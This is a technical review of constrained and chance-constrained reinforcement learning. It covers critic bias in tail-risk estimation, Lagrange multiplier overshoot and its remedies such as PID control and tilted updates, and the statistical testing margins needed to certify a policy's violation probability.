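A critic can also get the tail wrong even when its model can represent a distribution of any shape. A typical distributional critic predicts a list of quantiles and learns the 90% quantile from a loss that is nine times as large for a prediction one unit too low as for one that is one unit too high. To get a training target without waiting for the episode to end, it *bootstraps*, adding the cost of the next step to its own predictions for the state that follows. With γ = 0.99, a one-step target includes 99% of any error in those predictions.

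Estimating the tail wrongly can make a policy too cautious or unsafe. Suppose a policy has just learned to avoid a hazard 50 steps ahead. The critic corrects its predictions near the hazard first, and the correction then spreads back to earlier states. Until it reaches them, the critic overestimates their risk and the policy remains too cautious. If the policy instead starts to use a dangerous new route, the same delay makes the critic underestimate the risk.

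Kim and colleagues' SDAC algorithm reduces this bias by using the actual costs of several steps, and the critic's prediction only for the steps after them. After 100 real steps, only 37% of an error in the critic's prediction enters the target. However, a sum of 100 real costs is noisier than a prediction. SDAC therefore mixes targets of every length, giving the n-step target a weight of (1 − κ)κⁿ⁻¹, where κ is the *trace decay* (Kim and colleagues write it as λ). A larger κ gives longer targets more weight, which reduces bias but adds noise.

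For ordinary averages, this mixing is a standard technique. The difficulty with distributions is memory, since the combined target would have to include a separate set of quantiles for every length. Kim and colleagues show that the weighted sum of losses equals the loss against a single merged distribution, which SDAC builds backwards from the end of the stored run. At each step, it

1. multiplies the target from the following step by γ and adds the current cost,
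2. mixes in the one-step target, with corrections because an older policy chose the stored actions, and
3. compresses the mixture to a fixed number of quantiles.

They prove that repeated updates with the uncompressed version converge to the true distribution.

On four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each, SDAC's cautious setting met its constraint every time. During training, it had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method, and its returns were in the middle or upper part of the range. WCSAC's costs barely changed when Kim and colleagues set it to be more cautious, which fits their point about averaging CVaRs.

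Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the longer targets by varying κ on one task. As κ rose, both violations and the score fell. They conclude that the bias fell while the noise grew. If so, the short targets had mostly led the critic to underestimate the danger. But an unnecessarily cautious policy would also have fewer violations and a lower score, so these curves alone can't show that the critic became more accurate. Comparing its predicted costs with the measured ones would show whether it did.

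Even with an accurate critic, SDAC can estimate the tail wrongly. It learns a full distribution but reduces it to a mean and a standard deviation, and it limits μ + kσ with the same Gaussian factor k as WCSAC. At the cautious risk level of 0.25, k is 1.27. A normally distributed cost would then exceed the limit in about 10% of episodes, but without the assumption of normality, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability is at most 38%. Kim and colleagues concede that their constraint may reduce uncertainty rather than risk.

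### A tail from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory concerns the amount by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, this excess approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/b)^(−1/ξ).

The scale b stretches the tail, and the shape ξ determines how fast it falls off. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. A positive ξ makes the tail longer, and a negative ξ gives it a finite upper limit.

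Gao and colleagues use this distribution in an algorithm called Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO). At each update, EVO

1. estimates the average cost and collects the costs above it,
2. fits ξ and b to the excesses, including older samples that it reweights for the change in policy,
3. takes a high quantile of the fitted tail as a margin z, and
4. updates the policy as CPO does, but requires E[C] + z ≤ d.

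EVO also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often. In effect, it is an expected-cost method with a learned safety margin.

The theory requires a high threshold, but EVO uses the average, which a large share of episodes may exceed. Gao and colleagues found that the generalised Pareto distribution usually fitted their training data better than a Gaussian. They acknowledge that the fit can fail when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones, because the threshold is then too low.

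Small errors in ξ can have large effects. Suppose half the episodes cost more than average, the true excess is exponential with b = 4, the limit is 25 and the designer wants ε = 2%. If the fit gets b right but ξ wrong, the margin changes as follows:

| Estimated ξ | Margin z | Highest average cost allowed | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 4.7% |
| 0 (correct) | 12.9 | 12.1 | 2.0% |
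| 0.2 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 0.5% |

Errors of this size are to be expected. Gao and colleagues fitted the tail to 20 samples in their main comparisons. With 20 independent excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.22 when the true ξ is zero. In a real fit, the estimate of b tends to err in the opposite direction, which offsets part of the effect of the error in ξ. Reusing older samples reduces the noise, and in their experiments the fitted tail varied more without them.

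Gao and colleagues trained EVO for ten million steps with six seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. The baselines included CPO, WCSAC, and two methods that aim for zero violations, Sauté and Simmer. On the navigation tasks, EVO's return was comparable to CPO's and higher than those of WCSAC and Sauté. Once EVO's cost fell within the limit, it stayed there, while CPO exceeded the limit on one of these tasks. When they replaced the learned margin with a constant one, the policy still met the constraint but had a lower return. The method added about half an hour to a training run of eleven and a half hours.

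The theorem behind the claim of "zero violations" guarantees only that the *average* cost stays within the limit, not that every episode's cost does, and it assumes that the estimates are exact. According to another theorem, EVO's violation probability is lower than that of expected-cost methods, but the proof only compares upper bounds on the two probabilities, and a lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower probability.

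EVO tries to make violations as rare as possible. The designer sets d but not the risk allowance ε. To compare methods, Gao and colleagues divide the average return by the violation rate plus a small constant, and EVO scores highest on seven of eight tasks. This measure favours policies that are safer than required. If the constant is negligible, a policy with a return of 5 and violations in 1% of episodes scores 500, while one with a return of 10 and violations in 5% scores 200. A designer who allows violations in 5% of episodes would prefer the second.

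Such a designer could also use the margin if EVO calculated it from the tail quantile that leaves a fraction ε of all episodes above the limit, as in the table. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, so their results show that EVO can combine low cost with a competitive return, but not how much return it would gain if it were allowed to exceed the limit in, say, 5% of episodes.

### Small errors under a heavy penalty

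An estimate of the tail can also be nearly right and still make a policy much too cautious. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) found this in a small grid world in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their agent, DηN, predicts the distribution of future rewards and tracks the reward it has already collected. It had to reach an exit in as few steps as possible while keeping its total reward above a set minimum. The penalty was one point for each step and 50 points for each unit by which the total fell short of the minimum.

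The shortest route took three steps and gave a total reward of about −6. A five-step route avoided all the negative rewards, and a detour to one corner earned positive ones. With a minimum of −6, the three-step route was allowed and was the best choice, but the trained agents rarely took it. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that the agents slightly overestimated the shortfall and that the weight of 50 amplified this error.

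To test the idea, they raised the weight to 500. The change should hardly affect an agent with perfect predictions, because the best routes remain almost the same, but it should make an agent with small errors more cautious. The average number of steps over 30 training runs was:

| Minimum total reward | Steps on the best route | Weight 50 | Weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
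| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| 3 | at most 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

With a minimum of 0, the agent at weight 500 made an unnecessary trip to the rewarding corner and finished with an average of 1.7. With a minimum of −7, it usually avoided the short route, even though that route exceeded the minimum by a full unit.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. The five-step route loses two more points than the three-step one, so at a weight of 50 it looks better once the predicted shortfall on the short route exceeds 2/50 = 0.04. At a weight of 500, the threshold is only 0.004. Errors also tend to make the policy more cautious, because a predicted shortfall can't be negative, so any error is an overestimate when the true shortfall is zero.

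The experiment changes the weight, though, not the accuracy of the predictions. A tenfold penalty might also make learning harder in other ways, so an agent with exact predictions and the same weight of 500 would be a better control. The test also penalises the size of a shortfall, not its probability. Still, a Lagrange multiplier scales the critic's estimate in the same way, so a λ that rises too high can turn a small error in the tail estimate into a large loss of return.

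## Why does the Lagrange multiplier rise too far, and what corrects it?

After each batch of episodes, the ordinary update adds η(q₁₋ε − d) to the multiplier λ. Early in training, the cost quantile q₁₋ε can be several times the limit d. Later it can be at most d below the limit, because costs are never negative, so λ can rise much faster than it can fall.

Suppose the limit is 15 and the step size η is 0.01. If an untrained policy has a cost quantile of 60 for the first 20 updates, λ rises by 0.45 per update and reaches 9. Even if the policy then incurs no cost, λ falls by only 0.15 per update and takes at least 60 updates to return to zero. If the quantile is 12 instead, it takes 300. A smaller step size doesn't shorten the recovery. With η = 0.001 and the same costs, λ peaks at 0.9 but falls by at most 0.015 per update, so it still takes at least 60 updates.

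In practice λ only has to fall to λ*, the value that balances return and safety. If λ* is 3, falling from 9 takes at least 40 updates, and the policy learns little about its task during them. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause huge parameter changes, and several later methods do the same. This makes the weight on reward 1/(1 + λ), which is 25% at λ = 3 and 10% at λ = 9.

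If the update uses the violation probability p instead of the quantile, the imbalance is worse for stricter constraints. The gap p − ε ranges from −ε to 1 − ε, so λ can rise 19 times as fast as it can fall at ε = 5%, and 999 times as fast at ε = 0.1%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, uses multipliers on a violation rate, with a separate one for each spending budget, to control how often an agent overspends it.

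### Reacting to the current violation

The ordinary update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past gaps between the cost and the limit, except that λ can't be negative. Control engineers call this integral control, which is prone to the delays and oscillations described earlier.

Stooke and colleagues replace this rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industrial control:

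λ = max{0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂}.

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

The proportional term K_P Δ disappears as soon as the violation does. With K_P = 0.1, it adds 4.5 to λ while the cost is 60 and nothing once the cost reaches the limit of 15. It can't replace the sum, though, because if the policy needs λ = 3 to stay at the limit, the proportional term alone would let the cost settle 30 units above the limit, where 0.1 × 30 = 3.

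A simplified model shows why the proportional term also reduces oscillations. Let e be the excess cost, and let it fall at a rate proportional to how far λ is above λ*, so that ė = −k(λ − λ*). The dot means a rate of change. Under the ordinary update, λ̇ = ηe, and therefore

ë = −kηe.

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the cost oscillates around the limit forever. Adding K_P e to λ gives

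ë = −kηe − kK_P ė,

and the last term acts as friction. Stooke and colleagues derive the general version, in which the curvature of the problem may already supply some friction and the proportional term adds more.

The tests used Safety Gym with limits on expected cost. In one task, a four-legged robot had to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 50. Raising K_I alone reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but it also lowered the return. On a related task, the return appeared to fall because λ swung between extremes from one update to the next. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or 1 damped the oscillations over a wide range of K_I and kept returns high for K_I below 0.1. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining cost spike. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the ordinary update, where a multiplier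 that reacts too slowly permits violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy over-conservative.

Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both earned an average return of 2.91 during training. PID control had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99% quantile (83 against 64). An engineer with ε = 1% would have preferred the ordinary method, because that constraint limits the 99% quantile rather than the mean.

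An augmented Lagrangian has a similar effect to proportional control. It adds a penalty of (c/2)Δ² to the objective, whose gradient is cΔ times the gradient of the cost, so the effective multiplier is λ + cΔ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses this penalty to stabilise a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. Such a network can also cause excess caution by generalising a high multiplier from a hazard to the safe states around it.

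### Pausing the sum

Proportional control may end the early violations sooner, but the sum I still grows while they last. If ε is 0.001 and a policy violates the constraint in 60% of episodes for 50 updates, I reaches about 30. A policy that never violates the constraint then lowers I by 0.001 per update, so returning it to zero takes about 30,000 updates. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for the safe-set form of the probabilistic constraint.

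Their method, SPIL, combines the proportional and integral terms with *integral separation*, another technique from control engineering. With Δ = p − ε, each update adds K_S Δ to the sum, where

- K_S = 0 if Δ is above 0.2,
- K_S = 0.3 if Δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and
- K_S = 1 if Δ is below 0.05.

In the example, the sum therefore stays at zero while the policy is very unsafe. The proportional term, with the paper's gain of K_P = 15, still sets λ to about 9 during that time, but this penalty disappears once the policy is safe.

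Peng and colleagues tested SPIL in a simulation where a car earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. The gap had to stay above a minimum for 40 steps with 90% or 99.9% probability. Over five runs, SPIL met both targets and had the highest return of the methods that did. Proportional control alone missed the targets at a gain of 12 and oscillated at a gain of 80. Integral control alone, which is the ordinary Lagrangian method, oscillated at the 90% target.

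Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of integral separation by selecting five random seeds whose initial policies were safe less than half the time, then training those policies for 99.9% safety. Without separation, the integral term rose sharply, and the policies quickly became perfectly safe but earned little for a long time. With separation, the policies earned more and still met the constraint. Because the seeds were chosen for their unsafe starts, the test shows that separation can prevent the multiplier from overshooting, but not how much it helps in a typical run.

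Pausing the sum can also leave a policy permanently unsafe. At Δ = 0.2, the proportional term contributes only 15 × 0.2 = 3 to λ. If bringing Δ below 0.2 requires a larger λ, the sum never starts to grow and λ never becomes large enough. The designer can raise K_P, but making it very large brings back the oscillations.

SPIL also requires a differentiable model of the environment, which lets it compute directly how each action affects safety. In a longer version of the work, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) used SPIL to train a real mobile robot to avoid a moving obstacle. They report that SPIL learned at least five times as fast as a popular model-free method, but they credit the model-based gradient for this rather than the multiplier update.

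### Capping the multiplier or moving the limit

A simpler remedy is to cap λ, as *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In the opening example, a cap of 5 would shorten the minimum recovery from 60 updates to 34. But the cap has to be above λ*, which the designer doesn't know. If the cap is too low, the policy may never meet the constraint.

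*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and sets the cap at the largest one up to which the mean final return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The resulting caps range from 1 to 30. This rule limits the loss of return, but it doesn't check whether the policy is safe enough at the cap. On the training tasks, the average multiplier rose quickly and fell slowly even though it stayed well below the cap. It peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, within three episodes in most environments.

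Another approach is to relax the limit early in training and tighten it gradually. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start the limit at the policy's current cost C₀ and lower it smoothly to d. If the cost is steady at the start, the limit after t updates is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + at)e^(−at),

where a sets the speed. With C₀ = 60, d = 15 and a = 0.1, the limit is about 33 after 20 updates and 17 after 50. If the cost stayed at 60 for 20 updates, the ordinary update would raise λ to about 2.5 instead of 9. A policy whose cost kept pace with the schedule would not raise it at all.

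Zhang and colleagues combine this schedule with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which uses a running estimate of unexplained changes in the cost to help set λ. When they substitute this estimate into the formula for λ, they get a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving limit, plus a correction for the curvature of the schedule. So although they describe PID control as a special case of their method, it differs from earlier PID methods mainly in its moving limit and its way of choosing the gains.

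The method had the lowest violation rate during training in all eight comparisons (four learning algorithms on two navigation tasks), although several differences were small. On one task, in which a simulated racing car has to reach goals, the violation rate with PPO was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving limit and 79% for PID control. No measure of spread is reported for these figures. In the main experiment on the same task, the full method averaged 47%, with a spread of 22 percentage points across seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

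Slower schedules tended to do better. With PPO, the violation rate was 34% at a = 0.05 and 63% at a = 0.25. Tolerating a higher cost at the start apparently reduced violations over the whole run.

A smoother multiplier did not always increase the return. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of trained policies on a swimming task, their method earned a return of 29.4 with PPO, compared with 30.1 for PID control. With TRPO, a related algorithm, it earned 36.3, compared with 28.7. It halved the violation rate with PPO and cut it by two-thirds with TRPO. These experiments limited expected cost and did not include SPIL or TQPO as baselines, so they don't show which remedy is best for a probabilistic constraint.

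*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) also changes the limit during training, but it adjusts both a cost budget and a reward budget based on recent results instead of following a fixed schedule. CPO, Canary and the EVO algorithm of Gao and colleagues do not accumulate a multiplier, because they solve a new constrained problem within a trust region at each update.

### The tilted update

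TQPO keeps the ordinary form of the update but uses different step sizes for rises and falls. Li and colleagues estimate F, the proportion of the policy's recent cost quantiles that are at or below the limit, and set

η₊ = (F + δ)/(1 + δ) when q₁₋ε ≥ d, and

η₋ = (1 − F + δ)/(1 + δ) when q₁₋ε < d,

where δ is a small smoothing constant. At the start of training, every quantile is usually above the limit, so F = 0. With δ = 0.1, η₊ is then 0.09 and η₋ is 1, which makes λ eleven times as responsive to a shortfall as to an excess of the same size. (Li and colleagues give the ratio as about nine.)

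If these values multiply the step size of 0.01 in the opening example, λ rises to only 0.82 after 20 updates and can then return to zero in six. This calculation assumes the costs stay the same, but a lower λ pushes the policy towards safety less strongly, so the violations may last longer.

The bias toward lowering λ weakens as the policy improves. When half the quantiles are within the limit, F = 0.5 and the steps that raise and lower λ are the same size. When most of them are within the limit, the bias reverses and λ rises in larger steps than it falls.

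Li and colleagues also tried fixed, unequal step sizes, with η₊ = 0.2 for raising λ and η₋ = 0.8 for lowering it. This prevented the early multiplier overshoot but left the policy with 92% safety instead of the required 95%. With these values, λ stops drifting only when the total excess over the limit is four times the total shortfall below it, so random variation in the quantile keeps the policy less safe than required.

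Their convergence theorem doesn't cover the tilted formula as printed. The theorem requires the step size for λ to shrink towards zero, and faster than the step size for the policy, but η₊ and η₋ always stay between 0.09 and 1 when δ = 0.1. Multiplying them by a shrinking step size might fix this, but the formula doesn't include one.

### Did two points of extra safety cost the return?

Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO, which fits a curve to the tail of the cost, on three Safety Gym tasks. In SimpleEnv, the obstacles are fixed and the goal alternates between known positions. DynamicEnv places each new goal at random, and GremlinEnv adds moving obstacles. The cost limit was 15, the required safety was 90% or 95%, and each result is an average over five seeds:

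| Task and required safety | QCPO: return; safety | TQPO: return; safety |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv, 90% | 8.6; 92% | 16.1; 89% |
| SimpleEnv, 95% | 2.1; 97% | 14.2; 95% |
| DynamicEnv, 90% | 10.0; 91% | 14.4; 90% |
| DynamicEnv, 95% | 3.5; 97% | 12.5; 94% |
| GremlinEnv, 90% | 0.33; 92% | 0.77; 90% |
| GremlinEnv, 95% | −1.43; 94% | −0.66; 93% |

TQPO had the higher return every time, and its training time was about 10% shorter on average. But it fell short of the required safety in three of the six cases, so Li and colleagues' claim that it satisfies all the constraints is too strong. QCPO missed one target, by one percentage point. A small shortfall in safety can mean a large relative increase in violations. At 93% safety, a policy violates the constraint in 7% of episodes, which is 40% more than the 5% the designer allowed.

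On GremlinEnv at 95%, neither algorithm was safer than required, so extra safety can't explain their low returns. A robot that never moved would have earned zero, which is more than either algorithm earned, although the moving obstacles might still have hit it.

On SimpleEnv at 95%, poor optimisation probably accounts for more than half of the difference in return, as the earlier comparison with a robot that sometimes stands still suggested. Li and colleagues' ablation, in which they changed parts of the algorithm separately, helps to show where the rest of the return went:

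| Method, 95% required | SimpleEnv: return; safety | DynamicEnv: return; safety |
|---|---|---|
| QCPO | 2.1; 97% | 3.5; 97% |
| TQPO without tilt | 10.3; 96% | 5.3; 95% |
| TQPO with fixed tilt | 13.9; 92% | 11.9; 92% |
| TQPO | 14.2; 95% | 12.5; 94% |

The tilt accounted for about a third of TQPO's gain over QCPO on SimpleEnv and most of it on DynamicEnv. On SimpleEnv, TQPO without the tilt already earned 8.2 more than QCPO, which Li and colleagues attribute to a better estimate of the quantile gradient, and the tilt added another 3.9. On DynamicEnv, TQPO without the tilt earned only 1.8 more than QCPO, and the tilt added 7.2. Adding the tilt to QCPO also raised its return, and its safety fell from 97% to the required 95% on both tasks.

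The DynamicEnv result is strong evidence that unused risk does not explain the lost return. Without the tilt, TQPO used its whole risk allowance but earned less than half as much as with it. The tilted version violated the limit in 6% of episodes instead of 5%, but this extra risk explains at most 2.1 of the 7.2 difference in return if the agent is allowed to mix policies across episodes. An agent that used the tilted policy in five-sixths of episodes and stood still in the rest would earn about 10.4 and violate the limit in about 5% of episodes, if standing still is safe.

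Slow recovery from a multiplier overshoot is the most likely explanation for much of the rest. The tilt affects only how λ changes during training, not the constraint or the reward. If λ stays too high, the policy spends many updates learning mainly to avoid cost. By the end of a fixed training budget, λ may have fallen far enough for the policy to use all its allowed risk, but the policy will have had less time to learn to reach goals. The final safety figure would then look right even though the overshoot had reduced the return.

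The ablation doesn't rule out that a high λ early in training could also lead the policy to a poor local optimum, such as barely moving, that it doesn't leave when λ falls. Training the untilted version for longer would help to distinguish this from a delay in learning, because a policy that was only delayed would catch up. Li and colleagues also didn't test a version with equally small step sizes in both directions, so part of the benefit may come from λ rising more slowly and not from it falling faster.

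## How much margin does limited testing force?

An engineer can only estimate a policy's true violation probability p by running a limited number of test episodes and counting the violations. A policy whose p equals the allowed risk ε will produce almost the same results as one whose p is slightly higher, so a test strict enough to reject the second will usually reject the first. To pass reliably, a policy needs to keep p below ε by a *testing margin*, regardless of how the engineer trained it.

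### Counting violations

Suppose ε is 5% and the engineer accepts at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that breaks the constraint. She freezes the policy, runs n independent episodes and approves it if at most k of them violate the limit. Among the policies that break the constraint, the hardest to catch have p only just above ε, so k has to satisfy

P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k) ≤ 0.05.

This is the same as computing the one-sided upper confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 and approving the policy if the bound is at most ε. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer violations is 5%.

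If the test allows no violations, the condition is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The left side is 5.1% for 58 episodes and 4.8% for 59, so the shortest test takes 59 episodes. A 100-episode test can allow one violation (a policy with a true violation rate of 5% would pass with probability 3.7%) but not two (11.8%). A 1,000-episode test can allow 38 violations (4.3%) but not 39 (6.0%).

A policy needs more margin than the permitted rate suggests, because one with p = 3.8% would pass the 1,000-episode test only slightly more than half the time. The table therefore also gives the p that a policy needs for a 90% chance of passing. The last column gives the best return at that p on the earlier example frontier, J*(x) = 10 + 40√x. On the same frontier, a policy that used the full 5% would earn 18.9.

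| Test episodes | Violations permitted | Permitted rate | p for a 90% chance of passing | Best return at that p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 0.18% | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.53% | 12.9 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 17.1 |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 18.4 |

More testing recovers return without any change to the training algorithm, but each further gain takes more episodes than the last. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many test episodes. To pass with 90% probability, a policy needs about 3,700 episodes at a margin of one percentage point and about 15,600 at half a point. Stricter limits also take more episodes to test. The shortest test for a limit of ε takes about 3/ε episodes (2,995 when ε is 0.1%).

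The margin also depends on which statistical bound the test uses. Lu and Yi's model-free algorithm produced a policy with a violation probability of 12.6%, against an ε of 13%. To validate it, they ran 602,267 fresh episodes, of which 12.617% were violations. Their test adds a fixed 0.175 percentage points to the observed rate, so the policy passed at 12.792%. The fixed amount has to be large enough for any violation rate, including 50%, where sampling noise is greatest. A Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would have added only about 0.07 points.

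### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian engineer starts with a prior distribution for p, updates it with the test results and approves the policy if the probability that p exceeds ε is at most 5%. With a uniform prior, k violations in n episodes give a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and

P(p > ε | data) = P(Binomial(n + 1, ε) ≤ k).

This is the earlier condition with one extra episode, so 58 episodes without a violation are enough, instead of 59. The maximum for 1,000 episodes is still 38 violations.

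The two methods differ more in what their results mean than in the numbers they give. The first test limits how often the engineer would approve a policy that breaks the constraint. The Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular policy breaks it, provided the prior is reasonable. An informative prior can also shorten the test. If the engineer counts earlier simulations as equal to 30 clean episodes, she needs only 28 real ones, but about half of her evidence depends on the simulator being accurate.

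Both calculations assume that the test episodes are independent, resemble those in deployment and were not used to train or choose the policy. An engineer who picks the best of several candidate policies needs bounds that hold for all of them at once. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such bounds for language models, and *SMC-ES* (2026) builds statistical verification into an evolutionary search.

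### Tightening the limit until simulations pass

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, put a Clopper–Pearson bound inside the training loop. They control chemical processes, where several quantities must all stay within limits throughout a production run with probability at least 1 − ε. If the original limit on a quantity is g ≤ 0, they train the policy on g + b ≤ 0, where b is a safety distance called a *back-off*. The method finds the back-offs by trial:

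1. Train a policy with no back-offs.
2. Simulate it many times. For each limit and time step, set the initial back-off to the distance between the average of g and a high quantile of g.
3. Multiply all the back-offs by a common factor, retrain the policy from its previous version and simulate it again.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the probability that a whole run stays within every limit. Raise the factor if the bound is below 1 − ε and lower it if the bound is above.
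5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, halving the range of possible factors each time, until the bound is close to 1 − ε.

The back-off loop measures how often the policy breaks the original limits and adjusts the tightening to match, so it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible cost distribution, as a Cantelli constraint does. This removes most of the slack that comes from Cantelli's inequality but leaves the margin that limited testing requires.

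Petsagkourakis and colleagues' case study is a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment used in food and cosmetics. The policy controls the light and the inflow of nitrate. It has to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass below limits, although the starting concentrations and three parameters of the growth model are uncertain. They required 99% of runs to stay within the limits, with 99% confidence. The final pigment concentration was 0.159 with back-offs and 0.172 without them, a difference of about 8%. But the policy without back-offs broke both limits, so part of the difference is return that no compliant policy could achieve.

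The testing margin in this case study was probably large. The loop used 500 simulations per test, and at these settings a policy passes only if it violates the limits in none of them. The lower bound on the probability of staying within the limits is 0.991 with no violations and 0.987, which is too low, with one. The designer allowed a violation probability of 1%, but a policy needs one of about 0.14% for a 50% chance of passing and about 0.02% for a 90% chance. With 50,000 simulations, a policy could violate the limits in nearly 0.9% of them and still pass. The loop also tests a new policy in every round and stops when one passes, so the final policy needs another test on fresh simulations before the 99% confidence applies to it.

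A single factor for all the back-offs may tighten some limits more than necessary. In a follow-up, *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) treat the search for the smallest sufficient back-offs as a black-box problem and solve it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They note that overly large back-offs lower the return and can leave no policy that satisfies the tightened limits.

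*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) calculates the initial back-offs instead of simulating them. The method learns a model of the process that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is, then applies Cantelli's inequality. Because this back-off is usually far too cautious, the method multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1, which is tuned in simulation. For a normally distributed quantity and an allowed violation probability of 1%, the right factor would be about 0.23.

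Process-control researchers have since adopted the probabilistic constraint more widely. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of benchmark processes, includes the probability of violating any of the limits among its metrics. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a trend towards building constraint models and uncertainty estimates into the learning algorithm.

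### Certifying every policy with the same samples

With back-offs, each new policy needs a new batch of simulations. Lu and Yi's *Bellman distributional certificates* avoid this by estimating the environment once and using that estimate to bound the violation probability of any policy. The calculation uses the table described earlier, which holds the probability of a later violation for each state, remaining budget and time step. If the transition probabilities are known, the conservative rounding ensures that this table never understates the risk.

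In practice the algorithm has to estimate those probabilities. It draws N next states for each combination of state and action and records how often each one occurs. It then considers every transition distribution close enough to these frequencies to be plausible. When it fills in the table, working backwards from the last step, it uses the plausible distribution that makes a violation *most* likely:

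q̄(s, b, h) = max over plausible P of Σ_s′ P(s′) q̄(s′, b − w, h + 1).

With a chosen confidence, the plausible distributions include all the true ones. When they do, q̄ is at least as high as the true violation probability for every policy, including one the algorithm selects after seeing the data. So q̄ needs no separate correction for comparing many candidate policies.

The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose certified violation probability is at most ε − ¾ρ, where ρ is a safety margin the designer sets. If no policy qualifies, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

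Lu and Yi compare the result with the best policy whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most ε − ρ. With enough samples, the certificate overstates the risk by at most ρ/4, so that policy passes the ε − ¾ρ test and the search can select it or something better. For a return within r of that policy's, the number of samples needed grows roughly as

|S||A| [ 1/((1 − γ)³r²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

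where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of estimating returns and the second is the cost of certifying safety near the limit. Lu and Yi also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm of this kind can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

The second term contains the same 1/ρ² relationship as binomial testing. On a smooth frontier, a small margin reduces return by about λ*ρ, so halving this loss takes four times as many certification samples. The guarantee also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the NP-hard search for the best policy.

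### How many samples the certificates needed

The synthetic experiment used the same eight decisions as the model-free one, with ε = 13% and ρ = 0.35 percentage points. The algorithm chose among the 256 deterministic policies, and Lu and Yi repeated each test 150 times. The algorithm never returned a policy with N = 500 or 1,000. It returned a policy in 30 of the 150 trials with N = 2,000, and always did with N = 5,000 or more. Every policy it returned met the constraint.

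Always choosing the safe action keeps the violation probability far below 13%, so the refusals don't mean that safe policies were scarce. But at N = 1,000, the plausible distributions include some in which the safe action fails about 2.6% of the time at each decision instead of 0.2%. Over eight decisions, this gives a certified violation probability of at least 19%, so even the safest policy fails the test. At N = 8 million, the average return was 4.400, about 0.1% below that of the best compliant deterministic policy.

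The power-grid experiment used the simulated battery described earlier, with ε = 15%, 880 combinations of state and action, and 145 candidate policies. Lu and Yi ran 60 trials for each N:

| N | Trials that returned a policy | Trials that returned the best compliant policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 3,500 | 60 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
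| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

For N up to 3,500, when the algorithm returned a policy, that policy had a return of 4.452, compared with 4.464 for the best compliant one. The testing margin therefore reduced the return by only 0.3%. At N = 1,000, however, the algorithm used 880,000 samples without approving any policy.

Lu and Yi compared this with a safe approximation based on Markov's inequality, which limits the expected cost to εd. That method produced no policy until N = 20,000. Even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its best return is 4.455, because more data shrinks the testing margin to zero but can't remove the slack from Markov's inequality.

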